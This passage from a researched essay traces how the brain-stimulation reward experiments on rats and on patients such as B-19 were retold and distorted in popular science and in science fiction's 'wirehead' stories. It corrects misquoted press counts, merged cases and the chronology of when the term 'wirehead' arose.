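These effects should matter much less when food and current are both available around the clock. Even Olds's most persistent rat eventually had to sleep. A rat that wakes up hungry has a good chance to eat, because the food is still there and no recent pulse draws it back to the lever. It can also return to the food many times a day, so one bad choice does it little harm.

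Economists' methods offer some evidence about how rats treat the two rewards over the longer run. In a closed economy, an animal gets food only within the experiment. In an open economy, the experimenter also feeds it later in its home cage. Hursh and Roma (2019) explain in *Behavioral Economics and the Analysis of Consumption and Choice* that animals in an open economy readily let their intake fall as the number of presses per pellet rises, while those in a closed economy press more and keep their intake up. In work that Shizgal reports, animals that have to earn all their food can hold their weight steady, or even gain, over a wide range of presses per pellet.

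In 1981 Hursh and Natelson compared food with brain stimulation in a closed economy. As both became harder to earn, the rats kept up their food intake but gave up much of the stimulation. The stimulation therefore did not have a stronger hold on them than food in every circumstance. Rats can prefer it when each reward takes a single press and still treat food as the necessity when both take more work.

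Rossi and Stutz's experiment was a closed economy too, because their rats earned all their food in the session. The lack of outside food can't explain the starvation by itself. Their rats also faced a time limit, and the current took little effort to get and was as strong as they would work for. Strength matters a good deal. Shizgal found that rats chose sugar water over a weak current, even one they would have worked for on its own. They chose the current every time only when he turned it up.

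Rats can therefore starve themselves for brain stimulation, but the circumstances are unusual. The current is strong and delivered in or near the medial forebrain bundle, and food is available for only a short time each day. Even then, the eight rats in Rossi and Stutz's study that neglected water survived, and they neglected food several weeks later.

### The woman with the dial

The best evidence of self-neglect in humans is a case that Portenoy and colleagues published in the journal *Pain* in 1986. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes their description at length. The patient was a 48-year-old woman with chronic pain. Her doctors had placed an electrode in a nucleus of her right thalamus that relays touch and other sensations from the body. Soon afterward she noticed that the current also caused erotic sensations.

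She controlled the stimulator with a dial, so her case has no count of button presses. She got the strongest effect by leaving the current on at 75 percent of its maximum and often adding short bursts at full strength. The bursts aroused her but did not bring her to orgasm, and Heath's patient with narcolepsy had a similar experience with his septal button. She kept using the device despite several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat and the neurological and behavioral symptoms she developed at the highest settings.

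At the worst point, the patient used the stimulator all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the tip of the finger she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to increase the current. Sometimes she begged her family to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back. Over the last two years the doctors describe, she also had frequent attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself, went through periods of drinking far too much water and became almost completely inactive.

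This case shows, better than anything from Tulane, that a person can become compulsive about stimulating her own brain and neglect the rest of her life. B-19 had the button for a few hours in a laboratory, where he had little else to neglect, but this woman had her device for years while living at home with her family. B-19's protests could be explained by either pleasure or compulsion. The woman asked her family to take the device away and then demanded it back, so she wanted it even when she thought she would be better off without it. In terms of the distinction between wanting and liking, hers is the clearest human case of wanting that a person could not control. It isn't a case of wanting without liking, because the current still gave her pleasure, at least at first.

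The case supports much less of the popular image than it seems to. Her electrode was in a sensory nucleus, not in the septal region or any of the sites where Olds's rats pressed fastest. Linden attributes the effect to current spreading to nearby structures, which is plausible but means that nobody can say with confidence which part of her brain produced it. She also had the stimulator to treat chronic pain. If it was helping, giving it up would have meant more pain as well as less pleasure, and the pain itself could have contributed to her anxiety and inactivity.

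She did not starve either. The description mentions no refusal of food, and she drank too much water, whereas the rats ignored it. Linden nevertheless groups her with B-19 and concludes that both "responded just like Olds and Milner's rats," stimulating themselves to the exclusion of everything else. Unlike a rat, she could ask people to take the stimulator away, and she did, although it didn't work for long.

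It is hard to say how often this happens. Mind Hacks mentions a 2005 report of a man with Parkinson's disease who had an electrode in the right subthalamic nucleus, a small structure below the thalamus that helps control movement. Switching the device on and off gave him a feeling like morphine, and he became quite fond of it. Mind Hacks calls the case similar, but being fond of the switch is much less serious than using it until a finger is sore and neglecting one's family.

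## How popular science retold the experiments

Popular writers made up very little about these experiments. They usually began with a real count or quotation from a medical paper, then introduced errors through small changes. A writer might present B-19's highest count as his usual one, or describe a patient in words that had been used for the rats. Others merged two very different patients into one type, treated the number of presses as a measure of pleasure, or left out doubts that the researchers had expressed.

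### Early headlines and Delgado's summary

Headlines mentioned pleasure from the beginning, starting with the *Montreal Gazette* in 1954. Two years later, according to the subtitle of Olds's article in *Scientific American*, rats could "gratify the drives of hunger, thirst and sex" by stimulating their own brains. Lever presses can't show that a drive has been satisfied, and in Rossi and Stutz's rats, at least, the stimulation satisfied neither hunger nor thirst.

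Heath also received publicity through articles in *Time*, according to a New York Review of Books review of a recent book about him. But other psychiatrists were skeptical. At a symposium in New Orleans in June 1952, Heath reported that 13 of 19 patients with schizophrenia had improved markedly or significantly after he put electrodes in their septal regions. His colleagues objected that he had no adequate control group and no convincing theory, and that the electrodes might not be where he thought they were. The same objections applied to the B-19 study twenty years later.

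In 1969 Delgado described the Tulane patients in his book *Physical Control of the Mind: Toward a Psychocivilized Society*. He worked with implanted patients himself, so he read Heath's work with expert knowledge. But his summary of the two patients from December 1963, under the heading "Human Pleasure Evoked by ESB" (electrical stimulation of the brain), is misleading because it gives both patients the same favorite button. The man with narcolepsy pressed his septal button most. For the patient with epilepsy, Delgado wrote, septal stimulation "again had the highest rate of button pressing."

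There is no particular reason to doubt this about the man with narcolepsy, but it may well be wrong about the patient with epilepsy. The abstract of *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* doesn't name the sites, so it can't confirm either version. Still, Heath's conclusion there fits better with the rival version, in which the thalamic button was irritating.

If the rival version is right, one of the two patients pressed most at a site he disliked, which is a reason for caution in treating press counts as a measure of pleasure. Delgado's "again" instead presented him as a second patient who pressed most at a site he enjoyed. Delgado also left out Heath's own warning about press counts, so anyone who knew the 1963 paper only through his book would not have learned of it.

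In other ways Delgado was more careful than the writers who followed him. He included the narcoleptic man's impatience and the many unpleasant reactions in another team's patients. He also quoted the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who had never managed to produce joy or pleasure by stimulating the brain. Delgado accepted this for the cortex, the brain's outer layer, but argued that deeper sites were different. His own best case counts against that argument, because the boy who said "I like those" was responding to stimulation of a point on the surface of the temporal lobe.

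*The origin of pleasant sensations* covers a much larger sample than B-19's single case, with 10,106 stimulations in 329 patients being assessed for epilepsy surgery. Only 13 of the stimulations, in nine patients, produced a pleasant sensation, while 111 produced a negative emotion. The share of pleasant responses is far lower than in the series Delgado described, but the investigators in that series counted even slight sleepiness as a positive response. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* points out that epilepsy teams don't usually put electrodes in the basal forebrain. Heath's septal region lies there, so the new figures provide little evidence about B-19's site. They do make it very unlikely that brain stimulation generally feels good, as someone who had read only about B-19 might easily conclude.

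### How 1,500 presses became an hourly rate

Popular writers repeat B-19's press count more than any other number, and they have both raised and lowered it in retelling. Heath's three counts were 1,200, 1,500 and 900, which average 1,200.

*The Orgasmic Brain* (Hooper and Teresi, 1986), a set of extracts from their book *The Three-Pound Universe*, describes a patient who felt impelled to stimulate his septal region "about 1500 times per hour." The patient is clearly B-19, though they don't use that name, because Heath showed him pornographic films and hired a prostitute for him. B-19 made his 1,500 presses in three hours, so the hourly rate is three times too high. Hooper and Teresi also call him schizophrenic, whereas Moan and Heath mention depression and epilepsy in their abstract. Hooper and Teresi attribute the story to an interview with Heath, so the mistakes may have been his.

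By 2012 retellings again included the three-hour duration, but they left out the other two sessions. Kringelbach and Berridge wrote in Scientific American that B-19 pressed "some 1,500 times over the course of a single, three-hour session." The reviewer in The New York Review of Books gives the same figures. They are accurate, and 1,500 is only a quarter above B-19's average, so the distortion is small. But a reader who sees only one session takes it as typical and can't tell that B-19 pressed 900 times on another day.

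Berridge certainly knew about the other sessions, because he quoted Heath's sentence with all three counts in *Pleasures of the brain*, an academic paper he revised in 2001. A magazine article that opens with B-19 needs only one number, and the highest is the natural choice. Even in the 2001 paper, Berridge makes a looser claim, citing Heath and two other authors, that people have pressed such buttons "up to thousands of times in succession." B-19 never reached two thousand presses in a session, so if the claim is true, it must describe someone else.

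Gizmodo's *What's It Really Like To Have Your Pleasure Center Stimulated?* gives the lowest figure, 850 presses by B-19 in three hours, which matches none of Heath's counts. The writer credits John McQuaid's book *Tasty* and also mentions a press "roughly every twelve seconds," which is exactly the interval for 900 presses in three hours. The 850 may be a miscopied 900. Sensationalism doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the lower figure makes B-19 look less driven than he was.

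The same writer changes the order of events. Heath began implanting electrodes in patients in 1950, three years before Olds's first rat experiment, but in the Gizmodo version he knew what electrodes did to rats and then tried the technique on a human being in 1970. This order makes B-19 look like the planned human test of a finding in animals. The Gizmodo version also leaves out the earlier patients, including those whose use of the buttons had led Heath to doubt that frequent pressing meant pleasure.

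### Rats and patients in one story

Linden linked the animal experiments to the human ones more closely in his 2011 book, *The Compass of Pleasure*. The HuffPost excerpt lists the most dramatic results from a series of rat experiments. Rats preferred the current to food and water, males ignored a female in heat, and mothers abandoned their newborn pups. Some rats pressed for 24 hours "to the exclusion of all other activities." These results come from different experiments, but a reader could easily imagine one rat doing all of these things.

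Linden then uses nearly the same words for B-19 and the woman with the thalamic electrode, writing that, given the chance, they "would stimulate their pleasure circuits to the exclusion of all else." That roughly fits the woman at her worst, but Linden's own account shows that it doesn't fit B-19. After stimulating himself, B-19 agreed to watch a film that had bored and annoyed him before, and became aroused by it. He later had sex with the woman Heath hired, and after leaving the hospital he had a relationship with another woman for several months. The male rats in Linden's list lost interest in sex when they had the lever, whereas B-19 became more interested in it, which Heath's treatment depended on.

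Hooper and Teresi had asked Heath whether people were as compulsive as Olds's rats, and he said no. "People don't self-stimulate constantly," he told them, "as long as they're feeling good." He said the current had a big effect only when they were depressed. He also rejected Timothy Leary's prediction that kids would soon be demanding septal electrodes. Heath had reasons to play down the danger, because protesters had accused him of mind control in 1972 and a Senate subcommittee had called him to defend his work the following year. But he had seen patients use the buttons, and his answer fits what we know of B-19, who was severely depressed. In the extracts from Hooper and Teresi's book, Heath's answer appears only a few paragraphs after the inflated hourly rate.

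Linden's account of the woman with chronic pain leaves out some important details. He writes that the current gave her "an intense pleasurable and sexual feeling" and quotes her doctors on her compulsive use of the stimulator, but stops just before their sentence about her anxiety and inactivity. Berridge quotes that sentence and the doctors' description of a session in the clinic, where her erotic sensations were "often intermixed with an undercurrent of anxiety" and she also felt extreme thirst, heat and cold.

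*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) also reports that during stimulation she became weak and lost feeling on the left side of her body, and her verbal abilities got worse. These details make it much less obvious that pleasure kept her at the dial. When they are left out, she and B-19 both look like people who can't stop because it feels so good.

Medical writers also combine reports from different patients. In *Neuroethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for Mental Disorders*, Oshima and Katayama (2010) list mostly mild words that people used for rewarding stimulation, such as "cheerful," "alert," "comfort," and "relaxation." They also warn that patients could become addicted and stimulate themselves "for the entire day," at maximum strength and in some instances into convulsions. The abstract doesn't separate the patients who felt cheerful from those who had convulsions,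 so a reader may well conclude that the pleasant feelings led to the convulsions.

Readers can also get the impression that Heath's patients could press a button to have an orgasm. Hooper and Teresi describe orgasms lasting as long as thirty minutes, and the reviewer in The New York Review of Books describes a woman with epilepsy who had "repetitive orgasms." In both accounts, the cause was injected acetylcholine, not electrical current, and B-19 had an orgasm only when he masturbated or had sex. But the reviewer goes straight from the injections to Heath sending patients home with self-stimulation devices, so a quick reader could easily connect the two.

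### The corrections and their own errors

Berridge deserves much of the credit for questioning the pleasure story. In his 2001 paper, he reexamined what the patients in the published cases had said. He suspected that Heath, and perhaps B-19 himself, had inferred the pleasure, reasoning that stimulation "must be liked if it is wanted a thousand times in a row." This inference is the most consequential of the popular errors because it treats the number of presses as a measure of feeling. Gizmodo's writer describes the usual reaction to B-19's pressing and his protests: "Most people considered that a great indication of pleasure."

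Berridge also found a passage in a 1996 book by Heath, who recalled that patients usually said little more than "I feel good," even when he pressed them for details. Heath thought most people would find pleasure just as hard to describe. Berridge replied that a surge of wanting might produce the same words. Both points are reasonable, so we can't tell from "I feel good" whether a patient was feeling pleasure or wanting. Such brief answers do count against ecstasy, since people in ecstasy can usually say more about it.

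This argument became less careful as it spread. In 2001 Berridge wrote that it was "not after all clear" whether B-19 had ever called the stimulation pleasant. He described the evidence as equivocal and added that brain stimulation may sometimes have caused real pleasure. In 2012 he and Kringelbach wrote that they had never come across evidence that a patient found these electrodes expressly pleasurable. Gizmodo turned the doubt about Heath's summary into a claim that B-19 "never said anything about feeling great." That claim conflicts with the abstract by Moan and Heath, who wrote that he reported pleasure and euphoria. If one distrusts them, the right conclusion is that nobody knows what he said.

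Hooper and Teresi's book also contains evidence that the corrections should have addressed. Heath showed them a 1969 film of a woman who had spent years in hospital with a schizoaffective illness, which combines symptoms of schizophrenia with those of a mood disorder. She lay blank-faced in a soundproof room while a technician next door controlled the current to her septal region. Suddenly she smiled. Heath, who was sitting beside her, asked why, and she giggled and said she didn't usually laugh at nothing. After the technician turned up the current, she told Heath, "You must be hitting some goody place."

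The woman's remark is close to the exclamation that Berridge and Kringelbach could not find in B-19's case. She was not pressing a button, so she can't have based the remark on her own pressing, and she had no signal that the current had come on. Her giggling also sounds more like enjoyment than craving. The film still calls for caution, because Heath may have known when the current was on and he chose which films to show. But it is better evidence that septal stimulation can feel good than B-19's button presses, however many he made.

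The press count alone doesn't rule out the pleasure story. Gizmodo also argues against that story by asking what kind of pleasure button a person would need to press every twelve seconds, but people take bites of a good meal more often than that. The argument works only if the effect of each press lasted much longer than twelve seconds, and the count doesn't measure how long it lasted.

The table compares some of the popular claims with the earlier record.

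| Claim | Source the writer gives | What the earlier record shows |
|---|---|---|
| B-19 pressed about 1,500 times an hour (Hooper and Teresi) | Interview with Heath | 1,500 was his highest count for a whole three-hour session |
| B-19 pressed 850 times in three hours (Gizmodo) | McQuaid's *Tasty* | Heath's three counts were 1,200, 1,500 and 900 |
| B-19 never said anything about feeling great (Gizmodo) | McQuaid's *Tasty* | Moan and Heath wrote that he reported pleasure and euphoria; Berridge called it unclear |
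| Some rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour (Macmillan) | Olds's 1956 article | In Olds's 1958 account, the 5,000 came from one-hour tests, and the rat that pressed for 26 hours averaged a little over 2,000 |
| B-19 and the pain patient would stimulate themselves to the exclusion of all else (HuffPost) | Moan and Heath, and a case report | B-19 became more interested in sex; the woman neglected her hygiene and family at her worst |

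### The revival of interest in Heath

Lone Frank's book *The Pleasure Shock* (2018) drew new attention to Heath himself. Frank presents him as the forgotten inventor of deep brain stimulation, the use of implanted electrodes as a treatment, which most histories trace to France in the 1980s. A documentary, *Hunting for Hedonia*, accompanied the book. The host of the podcast *Stimulating Brains* adopted her description in the episode "Robert Heath, the forgotten inventor of Deep Brain Stimulation" and called Heath a remarkable pioneer.

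Frank went beyond earlier accounts by tracking down Heath's colleagues and watching his films. When Tulane refused her access to its archives on Heath, she got material from his son. In the 1950s Heath had claimed to have found a protein in the blood of people with schizophrenia that caused psychosis in healthy volunteers, but nobody could repeat the result. A psychiatrist who had trained under Heath told Frank that the "biochemist" who isolated the protein was a con man with no such qualification. Heath eventually learned that the man had left crucial information out of one of their papers, and got rid of him without telling anyone why. If this is true, Heath was prepared to leave a doubtful finding uncorrected to protect his program. Although the episode had nothing to do with electrodes, it is a reason to be wary of B-19's "overwhelming euphoria," which rests on the word of Heath and one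 co-author.

The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought Frank was much too kind to Heath. Frank calls him "a gifted, curious scientist," but the reviewer points to Baumeister's finding that two of the early patients died of brain abscesses after surgery and others had seizures and infections. The reviewer also doubts that history has treated Heath badly, since Tulane named a professorship and a lecture fund after him. In this dispute, B-19 is mainly evidence about Heath's ethics. There is little discussion of what the current felt like, and the 1,500 presses are repeated without the other two counts.

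Frank raised a newer question about how much happiness a doctor should allow. In *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, published in Nautilus, she describes the treatment of depression as a battleground for deep brain stimulation. Her book includes a case published in 2012, in which a young German man with anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, close to where B-19's electrode probably was. His doctors asked him to rate his anxiety and happiness as they adjusted the voltage, which nobody is known to have done with B-19. He was still sad and anxious at one volt, but at five he was so euphoric that he felt he was losing control.

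He was one patient, and he may have known which voltage he was getting. But he had felt the kind of euphoria that people associate with wireheading, and he asked for less. He wanted four volts, at which he rated his happiness ten out of ten and his anxiety zero. His doctors refused and set the device at three, which left him "relatively happy."

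## How science fiction turned the experiments into the wirehead

The American writer Larry Niven did more than anyone else to create the wirehead, in stories he published from 1969 on. He seems to have based the idea on Olds's rats rather than Heath's patients. He and other novelists gave the wirehead several features that no rat or patient had, and some of these now appear in accounts of the real experiments.

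### Stories before Niven's

A writer in the 1950s could easily learn about the rats from the press, including Olds's October 1956 article in Scientific American. By the spring of 1959, at least one science fiction writer had imagined a similar current running into a human brain.

Cordwainer Smith, the pen name of the psychological warfare expert Paul Linebarger, published the story "Golden the Ship Was—Oh! Oh! Oh!" in April 1959. In it, an admiral named Tedesco spends far longer than the rules allow with a pleasure current flowing into his brain, but rouses himself to deal with an urgent message. In *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a discussion on the Straight Dope message board, one reader points out that Smith used the device but not the word. Smith described continuous current and a user who overdoes it ten years before Niven, although his admiral is able to stop.

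Another reader in the same discussion traces the word to William Burroughs's novel *Naked Lunch*, also from 1959, and recalls characters with wired pleasure centers called wireheads. This reader had no time to look for the page, and someone who owned the book in Spanish did not remember this. Burroughs does say, in a passage about injecting cocaine, that an electric current could have the same effect on the brain, and the reader may have been thinking of that. The passage shows that Burroughs had the idea of electrical pleasure, but it is poor evidence that he coined the word.

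*The Final Circle of Paradise* (1965), by the Soviet writers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, is closer in theme to Niven's work. People in a rich, bored resort city use an electronic device that gives them pleasure so intense that it can kill them. They don't need surgery; they fit a cheap part into a radio and lie down in a hot bath. The novel probably did not influence Niven's 1969 story, because it did not appear in English until 1976.

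Brain stimulation also appeared as a product in fiction before Niven. In *Sales talk*, an older magazine story on Project Gutenberg, a salesman looking for customers explains the history of a company called Electronic Living. Its technology began with attempts to produce vision by sending electrical impulses to the brain, and the company can now reproduce every physical sensation through the same kind of connection.

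### The man in the armchair

Niven's story first appeared as "The Organleggers" in Pohl's *Galaxy Magazine, January 1969*, and he later renamed it "Death by Ecstasy." AbeBooks' *Death by Ecstasy*, a bookseller's page, reprints the opening scene, which takes place in Los Angeles in 2123. The police have found a dead man in a small rented room and sent for his friend Gil Hamilton, a United Nations detective.

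The dead man is Owen Jennison, a former asteroid miner. He sits in an armchair with a month's growth of beard, and a cord runs from a wall socket to a small black cylinder sticking out of the top of his head. Hamilton recognizes the cylinder as a droud, "a current addict's transformer." Jennison has starved to death, though he could have phoned the supermarket on the third floor and had food sent up. Rossi and Stutz's rats, by contrast, had half an hour a day to get everything they needed.

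Jennison's corpse is also grinning, which Niven explains by saying that little is left on the skull except dried skin. A corpse in that condition would grin however the man had felt. SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* nevertheless describes Jennison as smiling the whole time he starved. The reviewer inferred bliss from something that doesn't show it, much as Heath's readers did with B-19's button presses.

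According to SFF Remembrance, people in Niven's future usually think current addicts have only themselves to blame, because nobody gets a droud without knowing that addiction will follow. Hamilton can't believe that his friend Jennison would have chosen to die this way, and he is right. Someone who wanted Jennison dead got him addicted and left him connected so that he could not escape. The scene that did most to establish the wirehead is a murder made to look like suicide, but readers who remember only the armchair will think Jennison starved because he could not bear to unplug himself.

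### The origin of the word

The opening scene of this story uses "current addict," not "wirehead," although many accounts say that Niven coined "wirehead" here. One contributor to the Straight Dope discussion looked through the whole story in the collection *The Long ARM of Gil Hamilton* and found only "current addiction." The same reader found "wirehead" in the second Gil Hamilton story, *The Defenseless Dead* (1973), published in the anthology *Ten Tomorrows*. Another contributor had thought that Niven first used the word in *The Ringworld Engineers* (1980).

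The reader browsed a reprint of the story and could have missed a single word, and the reprint may differ from the magazine text. But the reprint came out after "wirehead" was in use, so Niven or an editor was more likely to have added the word than removed it.

Fans have since merged the terms "current addict" and "wirehead." The Larry Niven Wiki defines current addicts as wireheads and cites *The Ringworld Engineers* and *Flatlander*, a later collection of the Gil Hamilton stories. *Flatlander* contains the stories from 1969 and 1973, so citing it doesn't help date the word "wirehead."

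Another word in "The Defenseless Dead" was similarly misattributed. The philosopher Stephen Clark credited the story with inventing "corpsicle," a joking name for a frozen body, but Frederik Pohl, who edited the *Galaxy* issue in which Jennison appeared, had already used the word in a 1969 novel and, with a different spelling, in a 1966 essay. People tend to credit a word to the story in which they first noticed it. On present evidence, the character addicted to electric current dates from January 1969 and the word "wirehead" from 1973, though an earlier use may still be found.

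*Wirehead* then took on meanings that don't involve pleasure. In Bruce Sterling's stories, wireheads are people who can link their minds to computers. Programmers use the word for someone who is good with hardware, especially communications hardware. The Jargon File's entry says that this sense probably came from the science fiction term for a brain-stimulation addict.

### The tasp and the addict who recovers

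In 1970 Niven published *Ringworld*, which won the Hugo and Nebula awards and brought his future history to many more readers. It features the tasp, a device that stimulates the pleasure center from a distance, without an implant. Akin (2005) explains in *FDA Considers Approving Droud?* that, for fun, people hide in a public park, aim the tasp at a stranger and "make their day." Some strangers like it so much that they have a droud implanted. In the novel, an alien also uses a tasp to control a dangerous companion.

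The tasp is very different from self-stimulation. Olds knew that current was rewarding because the rat worked for it, but the person in the park has done nothing to get the pleasure and may not have wanted it. With the tasp, Niven assumes that the right current feels wonderful to everyone, even an alien. Real patients' responses varied much more and were often unpleasant.

In *The Ringworld Engineers*, Louis Wu, the hero of the earlier novel, has become a wirehead. His droud has a timer that cuts off the current after a set period. This makes his use more like that of Olds's rats than Jennison's was, since most of those rats had the pedal for only an hour a day. Wu eventually gives up the habit, and he is the only addict in Niven's stories known to have recovered.

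The rats had less trouble than Wu when the current stopped. Olds and Milner's first lever-pressing rat soon went to sleep, with no sign of a fictional addict's misery. But in a passage that Thompson quotes, Olds adds that the rat began pressing again after one free pulse, "as an hors d'oeuvre," and that the experimenters could repeat this as often as they liked. The rat stopped and relapsed easily, whereas in Niven's fiction quitting is almost impossible, but a man who manages it can stay free.

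### Rats or patients?

Niven's addict resembles Heath's patients in being a human with a wire in his head. Given the dates, it is unlikely that Niven based him on the most famous of those patients and uncertain whether he drew on the others.

| Date | Research | Fiction |
|---|---|---|
| October 1956 | Olds's magazine article on the rats | |
| 1959 | | Smith's "Golden the Ship Was"; Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* |
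| April and December 1963 | Papers on patients who stimulated their own brains | |
| 1965 | Two papers on hungry rats that chose current over food | The Strugatskys' *The Final Circle of Paradise* |
| January 1969 | | Niven's "The Organleggers" |
| 1969 | Delgado's book, with its summary of the 1963 patients | |
| 1972 | The paper on B-19 | Crichton's *The Terminal Man* |
| 1973 | | Niven's "The Defenseless Dead" |
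| 1979 | | Spider Robinson's "God Is an Iron" |

B-19 can't be the source, because Moan and Heath published their paper on him three years after Niven's story about Jennison appeared in *Galaxy*. Delgado's popular summary of the earlier patients, in *Physical Control of the Mind* (reproduced on HedWeb), came out in the same year as the story. But the story ran in the January issue, so Niven must have finished it before the year began and can't have taken the idea from the published book.

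Niven could have read the 1963 papers. The one by Bishop and colleagues was a three-page paper in *Science*, which is read by researchers in every field and the journalists who cover them. A commenter on the SFF Remembrance review, who has talked with Niven about these stories, says Niven typically found an idea in a science magazine or an Isaac Asimov article and built on it. Organ transplants, the other subject of "The Organleggers," were in the news at the time, and he might have learned of Heath's patients the same way.

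But Niven seems to have drawn on the rat experiments. In his stories, he explains wireheading by describing rats with electrodes in their brains that pressed a lever over and over, ignoring food, until they died. He had also minored in psychology as part of the mathematics degree he finished in 1962, when Olds's experiments were already well known and a year before either paper on the patients appeared. The patients in the 1963 papers are also poor models for Jennison, because none of them starved and the man with narcolepsy got better.

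Smith's story further weakens the case that Heath's patients gave Niven the idea. It described a man receiving the current in 1959, four years before Heath's group published anything about people pressing buttons to stimulate their own brains. Anyone who had read about the rats could wonder what the same current would do to a person, so Niven didn't need to know about the patients.

The source of the starvation in Niven's stories is less clear. Olds had written about rats that pressed until they were exhausted, but the papers on rats that gave up their daily meal came out in 1965, after Niven had left university. He may have read about those rats in a magazine, or he may have gone from exhaustion to starvation himself. Either way, the most likely source is an animal experiment. The 1963 patients may have made the idea seem more realistic to him, but he could have written the stories without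 knowing about them.

### Crichton's patient and Robinson's suicide

Michael Crichton certainly knew about Heath's patients. *The Terminal Man* (Crichton, 1972) begins with a history of treatments for psychomotor epilepsy, including a 1963 entry about Heath's group, who let patients stimulate themselves "at will, via implanted electrodes." Crichton signed this introduction in October 1971, before the paper on B-19 came out, so his novel doesn't depend on B-19 either. His hero has the same illness as one of the two patients Heath described in December 1963. The chronology ends with the hero's operation in 1971, and a reader who doesn't know the history can't tell that this entry is fictional.

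The hero, Harold Benson, is a 34-year-old computer scientist who has violent seizures after a car accident. Surgeons place forty electrodes in his brain and connect them to a small computer, which sends a pulse to stop a seizure when it detects that one is about to start. The staff then test the electrodes one at a time and find that one of them gives Benson sexual pleasure. Once the system is running, every approaching seizure triggers a pleasant pulse, and the seizures come more and more often. The hospital's psychiatrist realizes that Benson is learning to start them because each one brings another pulse.

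The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the 1974 film *The Terminal Man* similarly attributes the disaster to the brain's enjoyment of the computer's "soothing" impulses. But the plot would work even if Benson felt little. The pulse only has to make him more likely to repeat whatever came just before it, which is reinforcement in Skinner's sense. This makes Benson a better illustration of the rat experiments than Jennison, even though he has no lever. He is also an example of what AI researchers now call reward hacking. He doesn't tamper with the computer, which keeps sending pulses as its designers intended.

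Crichton also included the popular image, in a minor scene where a man asks the hospital's surgeons to wire his pleasure centers for continual stimulation. *Wired for Success*, a May 1972 review in the Harvard Crimson, calls him a potential "pleasure-addict" and counts the scene among the book's digressions. One surgeon turns the man away, remembering a Norwegian patient with schizophrenia whose doctors let him stimulate himself as much as he wanted, until he damaged his brain. Crichton may have had a real case in mind, since Oshima and Katayama mention patients who stimulated themselves into convulsions.

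Niven's word lasted, but in the 1970s more people probably learned about brain stimulation from Crichton. *Galaxy* had an average circulation of 75,300 in the year before it ran "The Organleggers," while *The Terminal Man* ran in *Playboy*, sold widely as a book and became a film. *A Technical and Ethical Controversy* (1976), an article from Fuller Theological Seminary, credits the novel with raising public interest in psychosurgery.

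Spider Robinson used wireheading in "God Is an Iron," which appeared in *Omni* magazine in May 1979. He revised the story as a chapter of his 1982 novel *Mindkiller*. A young woman, Karen Scholz, tries to kill herself by permanently connecting her brain to an electric current that overrides her desire for food and drink, but she survives. The novel also has a villain who can produce the same ecstasy in his victims from a distance, as Niven's tasp does.

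In *i want a new drug*, an online discussion of imaginary drugs, lucky (2006) writes that Robinson borrowed the concept from Niven. This is probably right, because Robinson uses Niven's word as well as his idea, and anyone could have taken the idea alone from the rat experiments. Histories of the genre don't always make the connection. Dynamic Subspace's *Neuroscience and Science Fiction Literature Chronological Bibliography* lists both *The Terminal Man* and *Mindkiller*, but has no entry for Niven in 1969, 1970 or 1973.

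Karen wants to die and Jennison is murdered, whereas most wireheads in Niven's future plug in for fun and starve by accident.

### What the novelists added

The biggest change was from single pulses to continuous current. Olds's rats had to keep pressing a lever, while Niven's droud runs for as long as the user leaves it plugged in. The user therefore starves for a different reason. Rossi and Stutz's rats neglected food because they were busy at the other lever, but Jennison had both hands free, so his pleasure must have been complete enough to make him indifferent to hunger. Pressing all day shows that a rat wants the next pulse, but not what it feels. Niven instead portrayed a man who sits in a chair and seems to want nothing more, a state of bliss that the rat experiments could not establish.

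Continuous current might not feel so good. Angermeier and Neill's rat tried to escape larger doses, and constant current alone evidently did not satisfy the woman with the thalamic electrode, who kept adding bursts.

Even so, continuous current appears in popular accounts of the rats. Doc40's *dopaminergic cliche* (2009) quotes one in which Olds and Milner continuously run a small current into several rats' brains. The rats stop eating, drinking and courting, huddle in the corners of their cages "transfixed by their bliss," and die of thirst within days. This account differs from the experiments Olds described and matches Jennison's story in almost every detail. The writer may never have read Niven, and could have reached the same story by exaggerating the same experiments. But a reader who learned about the rats from this passage would think Niven had simply copied the experiments.

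Novelists also turned the electrode into something a healthy person could buy. Unlike Heath's patients, a droud user has no illness to relieve, so pleasure is the only motive. That makes the story clearer than any of the clinical cases.

Science fiction also made the wirehead's death nearly certain. Rats starved themselves for current only in unusual circumstances, and no patient in the published cases did. Niven's wireheads usually die of neglect, even though they live among shops and telephones. One reader in the Straight Dope discussion remembers a later scene, in Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* series, in which wireheads are kept alive. A grandmother, mother and daughter, all emaciated, are wired to consoles, and someone apparently comes in every few days to clean them up and attach a feed bag. Gizmodo's article on B-19 presents the fictional outcome as fact, opening with the claim that we know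 such an electrode will turn a person into "a dried husk of a human being." The description fits Jennison, but B-19 left the hospital and started a relationship.

Finally, Niven made wireheading a test of character. In his future history, it is so cheap and so powerful that over generations it removes people without self-control from the population. This could happen only if self-control is partly inherited and most wireheads die before they have children. Niven also assumes in these stories that people who resist wireheading have stronger wills than those who don't.

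That assumption has more to do with how science fiction treated drugs than with any experiment. In *Drug Themes in Science Fiction*, a survey for the National Institute on Drug Abuse, Silverberg (1974) found that until about 1965 the genre treated drug users much as other fiction treated heavy drinkers, as people of weak character. He saw this change when middle-class Americans took up marijuana and LSD and some writers began to describe drugs as a way to a better life. Niven's addicts belong to the older tradition, although he wrote about them after the change had begun. Silverberg thought alcohol and heroin were the models for the imaginary drugs in such stories. The droud, which leaves its user slumped in a chair, resembles heroin much more than LSD.

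Half of Rossi and Stutz's rats went on eating and drinking, and the split exactly matched the position of the electrodes. By choosing where to put the wire, the experimenters had unknowingly determined which rats would keep eating and drinking, so the results don't support the idea that the strong-willed survive.

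## How philosophers and advocates of engineered happiness used the experiments

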